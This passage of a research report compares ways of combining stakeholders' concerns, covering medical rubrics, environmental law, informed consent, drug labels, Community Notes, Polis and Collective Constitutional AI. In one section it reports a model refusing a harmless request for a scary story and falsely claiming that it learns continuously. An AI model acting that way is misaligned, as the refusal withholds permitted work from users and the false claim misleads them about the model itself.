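Stakeholders should write their own lists first, because people who start from a model's list may not look beyond it. The board could then show them the model's extra suggestions and ask whether each one could change the decision. An item would join the union if at least one reasonable stakeholder said yes, and the rest would be dropped, however many models had proposed them. Nobody would need to decide in advance whether advice about reasoning counts as a consideration, because stakeholders would be unlikely to say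 it could change the decision.

Models should not replace the people who write the lists. Even when a model's rubric was long, comparisons found an average of 2.3 items that only the philosophers had listed, though the cases were selected for having many such items. Using one model's list to mark another also risks circular testing, because a concern that both models overlook won't lower the score.

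### Medical rubrics

Health advice is well suited to comparing broad lists with shared ones because many doctors can write criteria for the same kind of question. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, one earlier test, a healthcare dataset called VITAL, instead checks answers for values from an existing collection and has human or AI judges choose the more pluralistic of two answers. Such a test can show which answer is better, but not how many relevant viewpoints either one leaves out.

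The rubrics in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, include some criteria that apply to only one conversation and 34 *consensus criteria* that apply across many. In an invented example, a criterion for one conversation might require the answer to tell a pregnant woman to phone the maternity unit before setting out in snow, while a criterion for many conversations would have to be more general, such as "says when to seek urgent care".

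The two kinds of criteria resemble the union and the intersection of the physicians' considerations. A criterion for one conversation can include something that only one physician thought of, and can be as specific as the patient's circumstances require. A consensus criterion has broader support, so a developer whose system fails it can't easily blame one physician's preferences. But physicians agree more easily on general wording, which an answer can satisfy without mentioning a detail of the case such as the snow.

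Physicians can disagree about whether a criterion belongs in the rubric and about whether an answer meets it. Consensus on the list removes only the first disagreement. Two physicians may both want an answer to say when to seek urgent care, yet differ over whether "contact a professional if you are worried" is enough. OvertonBench had a similar problem with the public. Models often failed to cover the largest viewpoint, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this was partly because people who shared that viewpoint disagreed about whether an answer represented them.

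Adding criteria to a test does not always make it better at telling systems apart. Suppose one chatbot meets 60% of the criteria that physicians might write for a conversation and another meets 50%. With ten independent criteria, the standard error of the difference is about 22 percentage points, more than twice the real gap of 10. With 40 independent criteria, it falls to about 11. If the 30 extra criteria merely rephrase the first ten, the error hardly falls. Criteria that both chatbots always meet don't help distinguish them either.

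OvertonBench shows that even a long list of viewpoints may not distinguish well between models. Its 60 questions produced about 460 viewpoints, but when each viewpoint counted equally, only one of the eight models differed significantly from the average. The models may have been similar, in which case more viewpoints would have made the scores more precise without changing the conclusion.

Reusing a few consensus criteria across thousands of conversations can also make scores precise, and it takes less work than writing new criteria for each conversation. That may be enough for ranking two medical chatbots on general competence, but it can't reveal a concern that the shared criteria leave out. If no criterion covers language, a system that never asks whether a patient needs an interpreter loses no marks for it, however many conversations the test includes.

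## Law and medicine

Courts, regulators and doctors have spent decades deciding which considerations someone must state before a decision goes ahead. They differ in who sets the requirements and in the consequences for omitting something. Their experience is historical rather than experimental, so it can't show how the opposite rule would have worked in the same setting.

### Environmental review in the United States

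The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, covers projects that US federal agencies build, fund or approve. If a project would significantly affect the environment, the agency must first write an *environmental impact statement*, which describes those effects and the feasible alternatives that could reduce them. The agency may then approve the project even if it would cause harm.

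The agency begins with *scoping*. It announces the project, asks other public bodies and the public which effects it should study, and picks those that deserve detailed analysis. It therefore collects something close to the union of everyone's concerns and filters them by significance, regardless of how many people raised each one, so it may cover groundwater in the statement because of a single letter about a contaminated well.

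Statements still grew far longer than intended. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the act, said the text of a final statement should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually large or complex proposals. The Council on Environmental Quality (2019) later counted pages for 568 actions with final statements published between 2013 and 2017. Drafts averaged 586 pages, with a median of 403, and only a quarter had 288 pages or fewer. The comparison is rough because the recommendation covered the text of final statements and these figures are for drafts.

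The reviews also took longer than planned. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies that reviews of even large, complex energy projects should take only about 12 months. Reviews took four and a half years on average, across 1,161 with final statements published between 2010 and 2017 (Council on Environmental Quality, 2018).

Lawsuits probably explain part of this growth. Opponents can ask a court to set aside an approval because the statement leaves out an effect, but they don't win by showing that it discusses too many. An agency's lawyers therefore have much more reason to add a section than to delete one.

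In 2023 Congress amended the act itself to set limits of 150 pages, or 300 for proposals of extraordinary complexity, and normally two years to finish. Legal Planet (2020) had published comments in which law professors objected to an earlier proposal for limits because they feared that arbitrary caps on time and length would undermine the reviews. The 2023 limits exclude citations and appendices, so they shorten what most people read without necessarily reducing what the agency collects, and an effect that matters to people in one valley may appear only in an appendix.

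The limits remain in the act, but in 2025 the council repealed its government-wide regulations, including those on scoping, and left agencies to set their own procedures. The act still requires an agency to ask for public comments on effects and alternatives when it announces that it will prepare a statement.

The US Supreme Court gave agencies more control over which considerations they list in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board approved it after writing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued, and an appeals court ruled that the board should have said more about the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other.

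The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), courts must defer substantially to agencies on environmental effects, and an agency need not assess separate projects that its own project might lead to. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court need not always cancel an approval when the statement is defective. In the majority opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh blamed intrusive court review for increasingly long statements.

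The ruling makes shorter statements safer to write. The board may still discuss the concerns of people who live near the refineries, but they now have little hope of forcing it to. A similar rule would not excuse a health board from mentioning winter roads, because the longer journeys would result from its own decision to close the ward, even though it doesn't control the snow. If a developer later built holiday flats on the site, the traffic from them would be the effect of a separate project.

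### What public bodies must, may and must not consider

English courts face the question of omissions whenever someone challenges a public decision by *judicial review*, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful without deciding whether it was wise. In *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020), the UK Supreme Court restated three classes of consideration from earlier cases:

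| Class | Effect of the law | Possible ward item |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | A statute expressly or impliedly requires the decision-maker to consider it | The effect on pregnant women |
| Forbidden | A statute expressly or impliedly rules it out | A wish to punish midwives for a strike |
| Permissible | The decision-maker may consider it or leave it out | Parking charges |

The pregnant women are in the first row because the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to equality for people with certain characteristics, including pregnancy and race. The interpreter might qualify too if the language barrier mainly affects people of a particular ethnic or national origin.

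Leaving out a permissible consideration makes a decision unlawful only if the consideration was so obviously material that ignoring it was irrational. Decision-makers don't have to work through everything that might conceivably be relevant and explain why they rejected it. It also isn't enough that many people, even the judges themselves, would have considered the item. The test therefore doesn't depend on how many people support an item, and decision-makers have to consider far fewer items than the union of all stakeholders' considerations.

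In the Heathrow case, campaigners challenged a 2018 policy that favoured a third runway, arguing that the transport secretary had unlawfully ignored the Paris Agreement on climate change. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court found that he had taken the agreement into account through the UK's own carbon targets, on the advice of the government's independent climate advisers, and that it was rational to go no further. The Supreme Court did not decide whether ignoring the agreement entirely would have been unlawful.

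The judges also noted that the three main options for expanding airport capacity would produce broadly similar emissions. The Paris Agreement might therefore count against expansion, but it couldn't help anyone choose between the options. The same would be true of a language barrier if a health board were considering closing a ward and neither of the two larger hospitals that could take its patients had an interpreter. The board should consider the barrier when deciding whether to close the ward, but it wouldn't help them choose between the hospitals.

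The leading Australian case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), was about information left out of a minister's briefing. A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to Aboriginal owners. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, had an interest in a uranium deposit there but had not told him exactly where it was, so his report understated how much the grant would harm the company. The company later wrote to ministers to correct this, but when a new minister made the decision, his department's summary didn't mention the correction.

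The High Court of Australia held that the minister had been required to consider it, and that relying on his department's summary did not excuse him. Justice Anthony Mason explained that an omission matters only if the law required the decision-maker to consider the item and the item was significant enough that including it could have materially affected the decision. The decision-maker normally chooses how much weight to give the item.

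Mason's second condition resembles the expected-loss rule, since both depend on what difference the omission could have made. However, a court applies the condition when it already knows what the minister decided. The minister's department has to guess which fact might change the reader's mind when it prepares a briefing, and so does an AI that summarises a thousand letters for a health board.

### What doctors must tell patients

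Judges have used three standards to decide whether a doctor should have mentioned a risk before treatment.

| Standard | When the doctor must mention a risk | Well-known case |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | When no responsible body of doctors would leave it out | *Sidaway* (England, 1985) |
| Reasonable patient | When a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant | *Canterbury v. Spence* (United States, 1972) |
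| Particular patient | When the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would probably find it significant | *Rogers v Whitaker* (Australia, 1992) |

Under the professional standard, a doctor is not liable for omitting a risk if even one responsible body of medical opinion would also omit it. Doctors therefore have to disclose only the risks that all such bodies would disclose, though *Sidaway* allowed some exceptions for serious risks. The other two standards depend on what matters to the person having the treatment, regardless of what doctors usually disclose.

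The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) replaced the professional standard for disclosing risks with the other two. A doctor must disclose a risk that meets either one. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk of *shoulder dystocia*, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, didn't mention this risk. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

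Dr McLellan told the court that she didn't warn women like Montgomery of the risk because most of them would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The judges said that a doctor may explain why she prefers one treatment, but may not withhold a risk to stop the patient from choosing another.

The outcome also depended on how the courts defined the risk. The Scottish courts focused on grave injury to the baby, which was unlikely. The chance of damage to the nerves of the arm was about 1 in 500, and the chance of cerebral palsy or death was much lower. The Supreme Court considered the risk of shoulder dystocia itself, which was far more likely and could also injure the mother. By focusing on the rarest consequences, the Scottish courts had underestimated the importance of the warning.

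The judges refused to set a percentage above which a doctor must mention a risk, because what a risk means to a patient also depends on its nature, how it would affect her life, what she hopes to gain from treatment and what the alternatives are. They acknowledged that consultations are short and that their rule would make lawsuits less predictable, but thought respect for patients' dignity justified the rule. They also warned that "bombarding" a patient with technical information would not fulfil the doctor's duty.

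In *McCulloch v Forth Valley* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors don't have to mention every possible treatment, a question *Montgomery* had left unclear. Neil McCulloch was in hospital after an illness with chest pain and fluid around his heart. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, didn't suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because McCulloch told her he had no pain and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died four days later. His family argued that she should have told him about the drug, which some doctors would have prescribed.

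The judges explained their answer with an example. Suppose responsible doctors support each of ten possible treatments. The patient's doctor considers only four reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports her in rejecting the rest. She must tell the patient about all four, with their risks and benefits, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable. She need not mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors recommend them. Ruck Keene (2023), in *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent*, notes that the Court of Appeal had reached the same conclusion for England.

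The law therefore lets doctors decide which treatments are reasonable, while patients' needs determine which risks of those treatments they are told about. The judges decided against requiring all ten because doctors would have to describe treatments they considered unsuitable, patients might understand less, and fear of lawsuits might lead doctors to list every treatment, however inappropriate.

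These are good reasons for limiting what patients can sue over, but weaker reasons for keeping quiet. *McCulloch* doesn't prevent a doctor from mentioning a treatment she would reject. Dr Labinjoh had discussed draining the fluid from around McCulloch's heart, although she didn't consider that a reasonable option either. A patient who heard "some cardiologists would prescribe ibuprofen here, but I wouldn't, because you have no pain" could ask for a second opinion. An AI could mention the disagreement in the same way, as long as it also gave the doctor's reason.

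### Side effects on drug labels

US drug labels show what happens when adding a warning has almost no downside for the writer. Regulations require the label to list adverse reactions, defined as undesirable effects reasonably associated with the drug. There must be some basis for believing the drug causes the effect, so a single patient's cold during a trial should not qualify.

In *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) used software to count the side effects listed on 5,602 drug labels. The average label had about 70, the median was 49, and one had 525. Commonly prescribed drugs averaged around 100. Duke said much of this labelling had less to do with a drug's toxicity than with protecting its manufacturer from lawsuits.

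*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows why drug manufacturers worry about liability. Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug into her vein. The label mentioned the risk of gangrene, but a jury found that it didn't warn strongly enough against that method of injection. The US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of the label didn't protect the manufacturer. The jury's finding also shows that a list can include a risk without warning readers strongly enough about it.

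A more recent count, in *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA*, found 3,819 different terms for adverse events across 1,164 labels. This total pools all the labels, so it can't show whether the typical label has grown since 2011, but the study does show how labels separate the gravest risks from the others. Only 367 of the labels had a *boxed warning*, the most prominent kind, and these boxes used 460 of the terms. The adverse reactions sections, which nearly every label had, used 2,961.

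A prominent box may protect the most serious warnings from the dilution that Sivanathan and Kakkar found in drug advertisements, but it helps less with the rest of the label. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* notes that a label may report a side effect observed after the drug went on sale without giving the number of cases or the frequency. Readers then can't tell a common side effect from one that happened to a handful of people.

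Long labels can also be incomplete. *Dynamic enhancement of drug product labels to support drug safety* reports that labels lag behind research on topics such as dangerous drug combinations, even though regulations require this information. A tester who judged labels by length would miss these gaps.

### Core outcome sets

Medical researchers have a more deliberate way to shorten a list. A clinical trial measures *outcomes*, such as survival, pain or time in hospital. If every trial of a treatment measures different outcomes, nobody can combine the results, and researchers may overlook what patients care about. A *core outcome set* is a minimum list of outcomes that all trials in a field should report, though researchers may measure others as well.

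The researchers first gather a long list of outcomes from published studies and interviews, then ask stakeholder groups to vote on it. The vote usually follows the *Delphi method*, in which people score each outcome, see how others scored it and score it again. On the usual scale of 1 to 9, a score of 7 or more means the outcome is critical.

In *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care*, Bakhbakhi, Davies and colleagues (2025) found 391 outcomes in 240 studies. Interviews with bereaved parents added 298 more. The researchers merged and reworded these into 100 outcomes for a survey. Parents, relatives, professionals and researchers took part, and 542 people began the survey. Participants suggested eight more after the first round.

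The researchers planned to keep an outcome if more than 70% of either the parents or the professionals rated it critical and few people in at least one group considered it unimportant. More than 77 outcomes met this rule, which was too many to discuss, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75% and tightened the condition about low ratings. This left 65. After four meetings, the final set had eight outcomes for all studies of stillbirth care and 11 for particular kinds of study, such as those on later pregnancies.

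The final eight included isolation and the effect on parents' work. Earlier interviews had found that both mattered to parents, but studies had not consistently measured them. Stigma had not passed the survey, but people at the meetings put it back. The researchers also held the first meeting for parents alone, in case the presence of professionals intimidated them.

These precautions didn't help people who never entered the survey, since a vote by stakeholder group can protect a minority only if its members can take part. The survey was available only in English, because the researchers lacked the resources to translate it, and 95.6% of the parents came from high-income countries.

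In *How to reach agreement*, Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023) show how much the voting rule matters. They applied nine rules that other projects had used to the final scores from two completed surveys, one on gastroschisis, a condition in which a baby is born with its bowel outside its body, and one on the care of newborns in general. The table gives five of the rules. The numbers of final outcomes that passed are calculated from the paper's accuracy scores.

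| Share that had to rate the outcome critical | Gastroschisis: passed, of 87 | Of the 8 final outcomes | Newborn care: passed, of 114 | Of the 12 final outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of all participants | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Over 70% in every group | 18 | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Over 70% in every group, or 90% in any one group | 27 | 5 | 20 | 12 |
| Over 70% of all participants | 27 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
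| Median score of at least 7 in every group | 39 | 8 | 44 | 12 |

(The three rules with a 70% threshold also limit how many participants may give an outcome a score of 1 to 3.)

Requiring agreement in every group kept 18 outcomes in one survey and 15 in the other. Also keeping any outcome that a single group strongly supported added nine and five, respectively. Only one of these 14 additions, in the newborn survey, was in a final set. One group's strong support may be a poor guide to importance, or the final meetings may have preferred outcomes with wider support, but the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

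The final sets are not a neutral test of these rules either, because each project had used one of the rules to decide what its meeting would discuss. The gastroschisis project required over 70% of all participants, and the newborn project required over 70% in every group. Based on the figures, one final outcome in each project appears to have failed the project's own rule, as stigma did in the stillbirth study. A vote followed by a discussion seems safer than a vote alone, because the discussion can restore an outcome that the threshold excluded.

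Projects also change their thresholds when the list comes out too long or too short. In *Core outcome set for symptomatic uncomplicated gallstone disease*, 21 outcomes passed a 70% threshold, so the researchers raised it to 95%. *The RoboCOS Study*, on robotic surgery, set the threshold at 90% for patient outcomes and 70% for others, so that each of four core areas would keep at least one outcome. In both cases, the researchers took the sensible precaution of changing the threshold without seeing which outcomes it would affect. Even so, the threshold may depend more on how much space people think they have than on any principle about agreement.

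A developer could structure a rubric about hospital closures like the stillbirth set. A short list of criteria, such as travel time and safety, would apply to every closure. Others would apply only in certain circumstances. For example, an answer about a district with minority-language speakers would lose marks if it didn't mention interpreters.

### Advice that can continue

The length of labels and impact statements is poor evidence of how long a list of every stakeholder's considerations would naturally become. Lawyers made these documents longer because an omission could cost millions, while an unnecessary line cost almost nothing. A developer who only wanted to help a health board would not have that reason to add unnecessary items.

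The law of consent also assumes that the person receiving the advice bears the risk. Montgomery was deciding about her own body, but a health board decides for other people, and its members may never need the maternity ward or an interpreter. An AI that included only what this reader would find significant could leave out the people whom the closure affects most. It should instead include what the stakeholders would want the board to know.

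Impact statements and labels also have to serve every reader with one fixed text, whereas an AI can give a short answer first and explain any item when the user asks. This makes a long list much easier to handle, but people can only ask about something if they have some idea that it exists. In *Rogers v Whitaker*, Maree Whitaker was nearly blind in one eye and was considering surgery on it. She questioned her surgeon incessantly about possible complications and was anxious to protect her good eye, but she never asked specifically whether the surgery could damage it. He didn't tell her about the risk of roughly 1 in 14,000 that it would, and she lost the sight of that eye. An AI can leave the details for later questions, but its first answer should at least mention each grave risk.

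## Deployed systems and the rules AI developers set

The social network X runs *Community Notes*, a system designed to publish only what people on opposing sides both accept. It launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct other people's posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

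### How Community Notes finds agreement across sides

A simple vote would let the larger side publish whatever it liked. To prevent this, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that person *u* gives note *n* as a sum of four parts:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is how generous raters are in general, and *i*ᵤ is how much more generous this rater is. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is high when the note appeals to the rater's side. *i*ₙ is the note's general helpfulness, and X shows the note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40. The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from which notes they rate alike, without any data on their politics.

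Suppose *μ* is 0.2 and all raters are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is 0. Nine out of ten raters are on side A and have a viewpoint of +1, and the rest are on side B and have a viewpoint of −1.

| Note | Helpful ratings from side A | From side B | From all raters | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked fairly well by both sides | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Loved by side A only | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |

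Birdwatch's earlier rule required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful, so it would have shown the second note and hidden the first.

The real calculation also penalises large values, five times as heavily for general helpfulness as for viewpoints. The algorithm therefore attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can, which makes it harder for a note to reach 0.40, especially with few ratings.

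The separation is less clean than the formula suggests because, as *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) points out, the zero point of the viewpoint scale is arbitrary. In the example, subtracting 0.3 from every rater's viewpoint and adding 0.15 to the second note's general helpfulness leaves every predicted rating unchanged, but the note now scores 0.45 and X would show it. The penalties favor one zero point over others, but they do so by the size of the numbers, which doesn't guarantee that zero is politically neutral.

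In practice, general helpfulness seems to decide what X publishes. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a version with two viewpoint scales to X's data and finds that the main scale can't distinguish published notes from rejected ones, scoring 0.44 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

In the ward case, a single minority-language speaker could write the note about the interpreter, and a rule like this would publish it if people for and against the closure found it helpful. This is less strict than the intersection rule, because a few people on each side can reject the note without blocking it.

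### What X publishes and what it leaves out

The notes that X shows are mostly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. It also cites studies that found that people trust a note explaining the problem more than a generic warning, and that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears.

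Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm in survey experiments. People who saw notes it had selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes selected by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Democrats rated the algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes selected by the simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

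X never shows most Community Notes to the public. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), raters reached a consensus on only 11.5% of notes, and the other 88.5% stayed at "needs more ratings". *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the first four years, reports that 91% of posts with a proposed note never got one that reached helpful status. In this report's terms, the system has high validity and low coverage. Wojcik and colleagues chose this tradeoff because they thought publishing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

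Disagreement isn't the only reason notes stay hidden. Some are wrong or unnecessary, and many lack readers. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of being shown, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer. If the interpreter note were marked "needs more ratings", the board couldn't tell whether people had rejected it or never seen it.

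But disagreement does hide some accurate notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, cited in the four-year review, found that accurate notes were less likely to reach helpful status on more polarising subjects, such as a national election. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared topics before and after October 2022, when X relaxed its definition of helpful. The share of posts whose first note became helpful rose from 6% to 20% for uncontroversial topics, but only from 6% to 13% for controversial ones.

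Waiting for agreement also takes time. According to the four-year review, only 13.5% of the notes that eventually become helpful have appeared by the time their post reaches its half-life. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which notes cut reposts by about 50% when attached within 12 hours, but by less than 10% when attached after about 48 hours. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that criticism of these delays led X to pilot a new way of combining ratings in November 2025. A health board has months to decide, so speed matters less to it than coverage.

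### How the rule changes what people say

Since September 2022, X has also given contributors points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and taken points away when they don't. Newcomers need enough points before they can write notes.

Alimohammadi and colleagues think this pushes people in the minority to conform. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well the notes matched their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The minority also rated proportionally fewer notes on controversial subjects. Other things changed at X in those months, so the comparison can't prove that the points system caused the shift, but the system does give raters an incentive to conform. If a board invited back only the stakeholders whose earlier concerns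 had made the final list, the minority-language speakers would have good reason to stop mentioning interpreters.

Opponents can also get a note removed after X has published it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that notes disappear largely because of negative ratings from a small group whose views differ from those of the note's supporters. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to vote down a note that refuted one of its posts about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had been rated helpful within about three hours and lost that status about a day later. The magazine found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

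This is the veto that a single stakeholder has under the intersection rule, except that it takes a crowd to use it.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes, though people still decide which notes appear. By September 2026, the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI and rely on the operator's own figures.

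The largest AI writer is the company's own Community Writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, but used only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Both kinds of writer proposed notes on the other 28%, so removing either would have left many posts without a note. Miller and colleagues say human notes often do well on topics that change quickly or need nuance.

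The Community Writer also predicts which notes raters will accept, and discards the rest. In its largest feed of posts, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts in June but submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and X showed notes on 946. After submission, another model tracks the ratings, sorted by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes notes that it predicts will fail. It can delete a note after only three ratings if its confidence is high enough.

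This saves volunteers from reading bad notes, and many of the discarded drafts probably had poor sources or corrected something trivial. But the filters discard notes that are predicted to fail, and a note can fail because it is wrong or because one side dislikes it. A similar system for the health board might drop any mention of the interpreter before anyone had read it.

Independent developers have had more modest results. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which X showed 13% of one AI system's notes and 18% of human notes. Raters judged 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human notes unhelpful. The AI system submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which may explain part of the gap in how many notes X showed.

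X is also testing notes that people and AI write together. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how an experienced writer flags a post, a language model drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. This resembles the critique stage of the Habermas Machine. But once a note is rated helpful, X requires a very strong reason to change it, unless it is inaccurate. Someone who then notices that the note omits an important fact may be too late to get it added.

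### Polis and group-informed consensus

*Polis* is an open-source website on which people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Its designers built it in response to communication problems in Iran's Green Revolution and the Occupy Wall Street protests, according to Participedia's *Polis* (2023). The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports.

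The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how it scores a statement *s*. Let *N* be the number of people in group *g* who vote on the statement and *A* the number who agree. Then

$$\text{Consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g(s)+1}{N_g(s)+2}.$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator sets this estimate to one half when nobody has voted.

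Suppose 98 majority-language residents and 18 minority-language speakers vote on three statements about the ward, and the software identifies them as two groups.

| Statement | Majority-language residents who agree | Minority-language speakers who agree | Everyone who agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winter road is dangerous | 89 of 98 | 17 of 18 | 91% | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 |
| The ward costs too much | 94 of 98 | 1 of 18 | 82% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
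| The lack of an interpreter should count | 19 of 98 | 18 of 18 | 32% | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 |

The score stops the majority from presenting its view about cost as everyone's view, even though 82% of voters share it. But it also drops the interpreter, which every minority-language speaker supports. The formula keeps other people's statements from being adopted over a group's objections, but it doesn't help the group get its own concerns onto the list.

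A "pass" counts as a vote without agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does. The 79 majority-language residents who didn't agree about the interpreter may have no objection to counting it and may have pressed "pass" because they never needed one. A board could find out by reporting passes separately, or by telling people before they vote that the other hospital has no interpreter.

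The Computational Democracy Project warns that the result also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it divided the residents into supporters and opponents of the closure, with minority-language speakers in both groups, those speakers' objection to the statement about cost might no longer block it. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five.

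### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which built on Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. In this method, a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called its constitution.

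The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups.

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, another name for the Polis score, and kept those that scored about 0.723 or higher. With two groups, a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed, or at least 85% of each if support was equal. The researchers chose this cut-off because it gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, more of the public's statements would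 have passed. After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles.

The final constitution left out divisive statements. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. The model therefore got no guidance on a conflict central to many political questions. The researchers had also seeded the vote with a statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, but no such principle is among the final 75.

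Yet two of the principles that passed favor breadth. Under one, the model should prefer answers with balanced information that "reflects all sides of a situation", and under the other, it should prefer answers that acknowledge more than one correct answer. People who disagree about what matters can evidently agree that an AI should present both views. This is the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer describe, and it suggests a way to combine the two rules. Stakeholders could decide by wide agreement how an AI should handle their concerns, and then each group could add its own concerns.

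*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, since the smaller group could block any principle by voting against it. The objection applies better to minorities too small for Polis to identify as a group, because they had no more influence than any other handful of voters.

### Whether the model followed its constitution

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, nobody had yet investigated how closely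 a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

Huang and colleagues give examples that show popular principles can produce bad answers. "Choose the response that is least scary" passed the vote, and the public model then refused a user's request for a very scary story. Another principle favours answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed to be continuously learning, whereas the other model correctly said that it did not learn from experience. Participants who voted for these principles probably didn't intend such answers.

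A principle in favour of presenting all sides can lead a model to say less. When the researchers gave both models questions from political opinion surveys, the public model declined to answer more often than the other, and its answers matched those of every political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. These questions require choosing a position, so a model can decline them and still present all sides when someone asks for them.

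### What developers' own rules ask for

Companies usually write these rules themselves. Anthropic's constitution at the time of the experiment discouraged answers that might offend, and several of its principles concerned non-Western audiences. It had no close equivalent of the public's principle about presenting all sides. The model trained on it responded that it had no view on whether the moon landing was fake, while the model trained on the public's principles responded with an explanation of the evidence that it was real.

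OpenAI's public *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a framework that people outside the company can read and debate. Models should follow a chain of command that includes the document itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI's stated reason is respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

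The people a decision affects have no place in that chain unless they also give instructions. A health board could ask for the case for closing the ward, and the minority-language speakers would have no authority to ask for anything else. The document accounts for their interests through one of the goals in its preamble, to prevent serious harm to users "or others".

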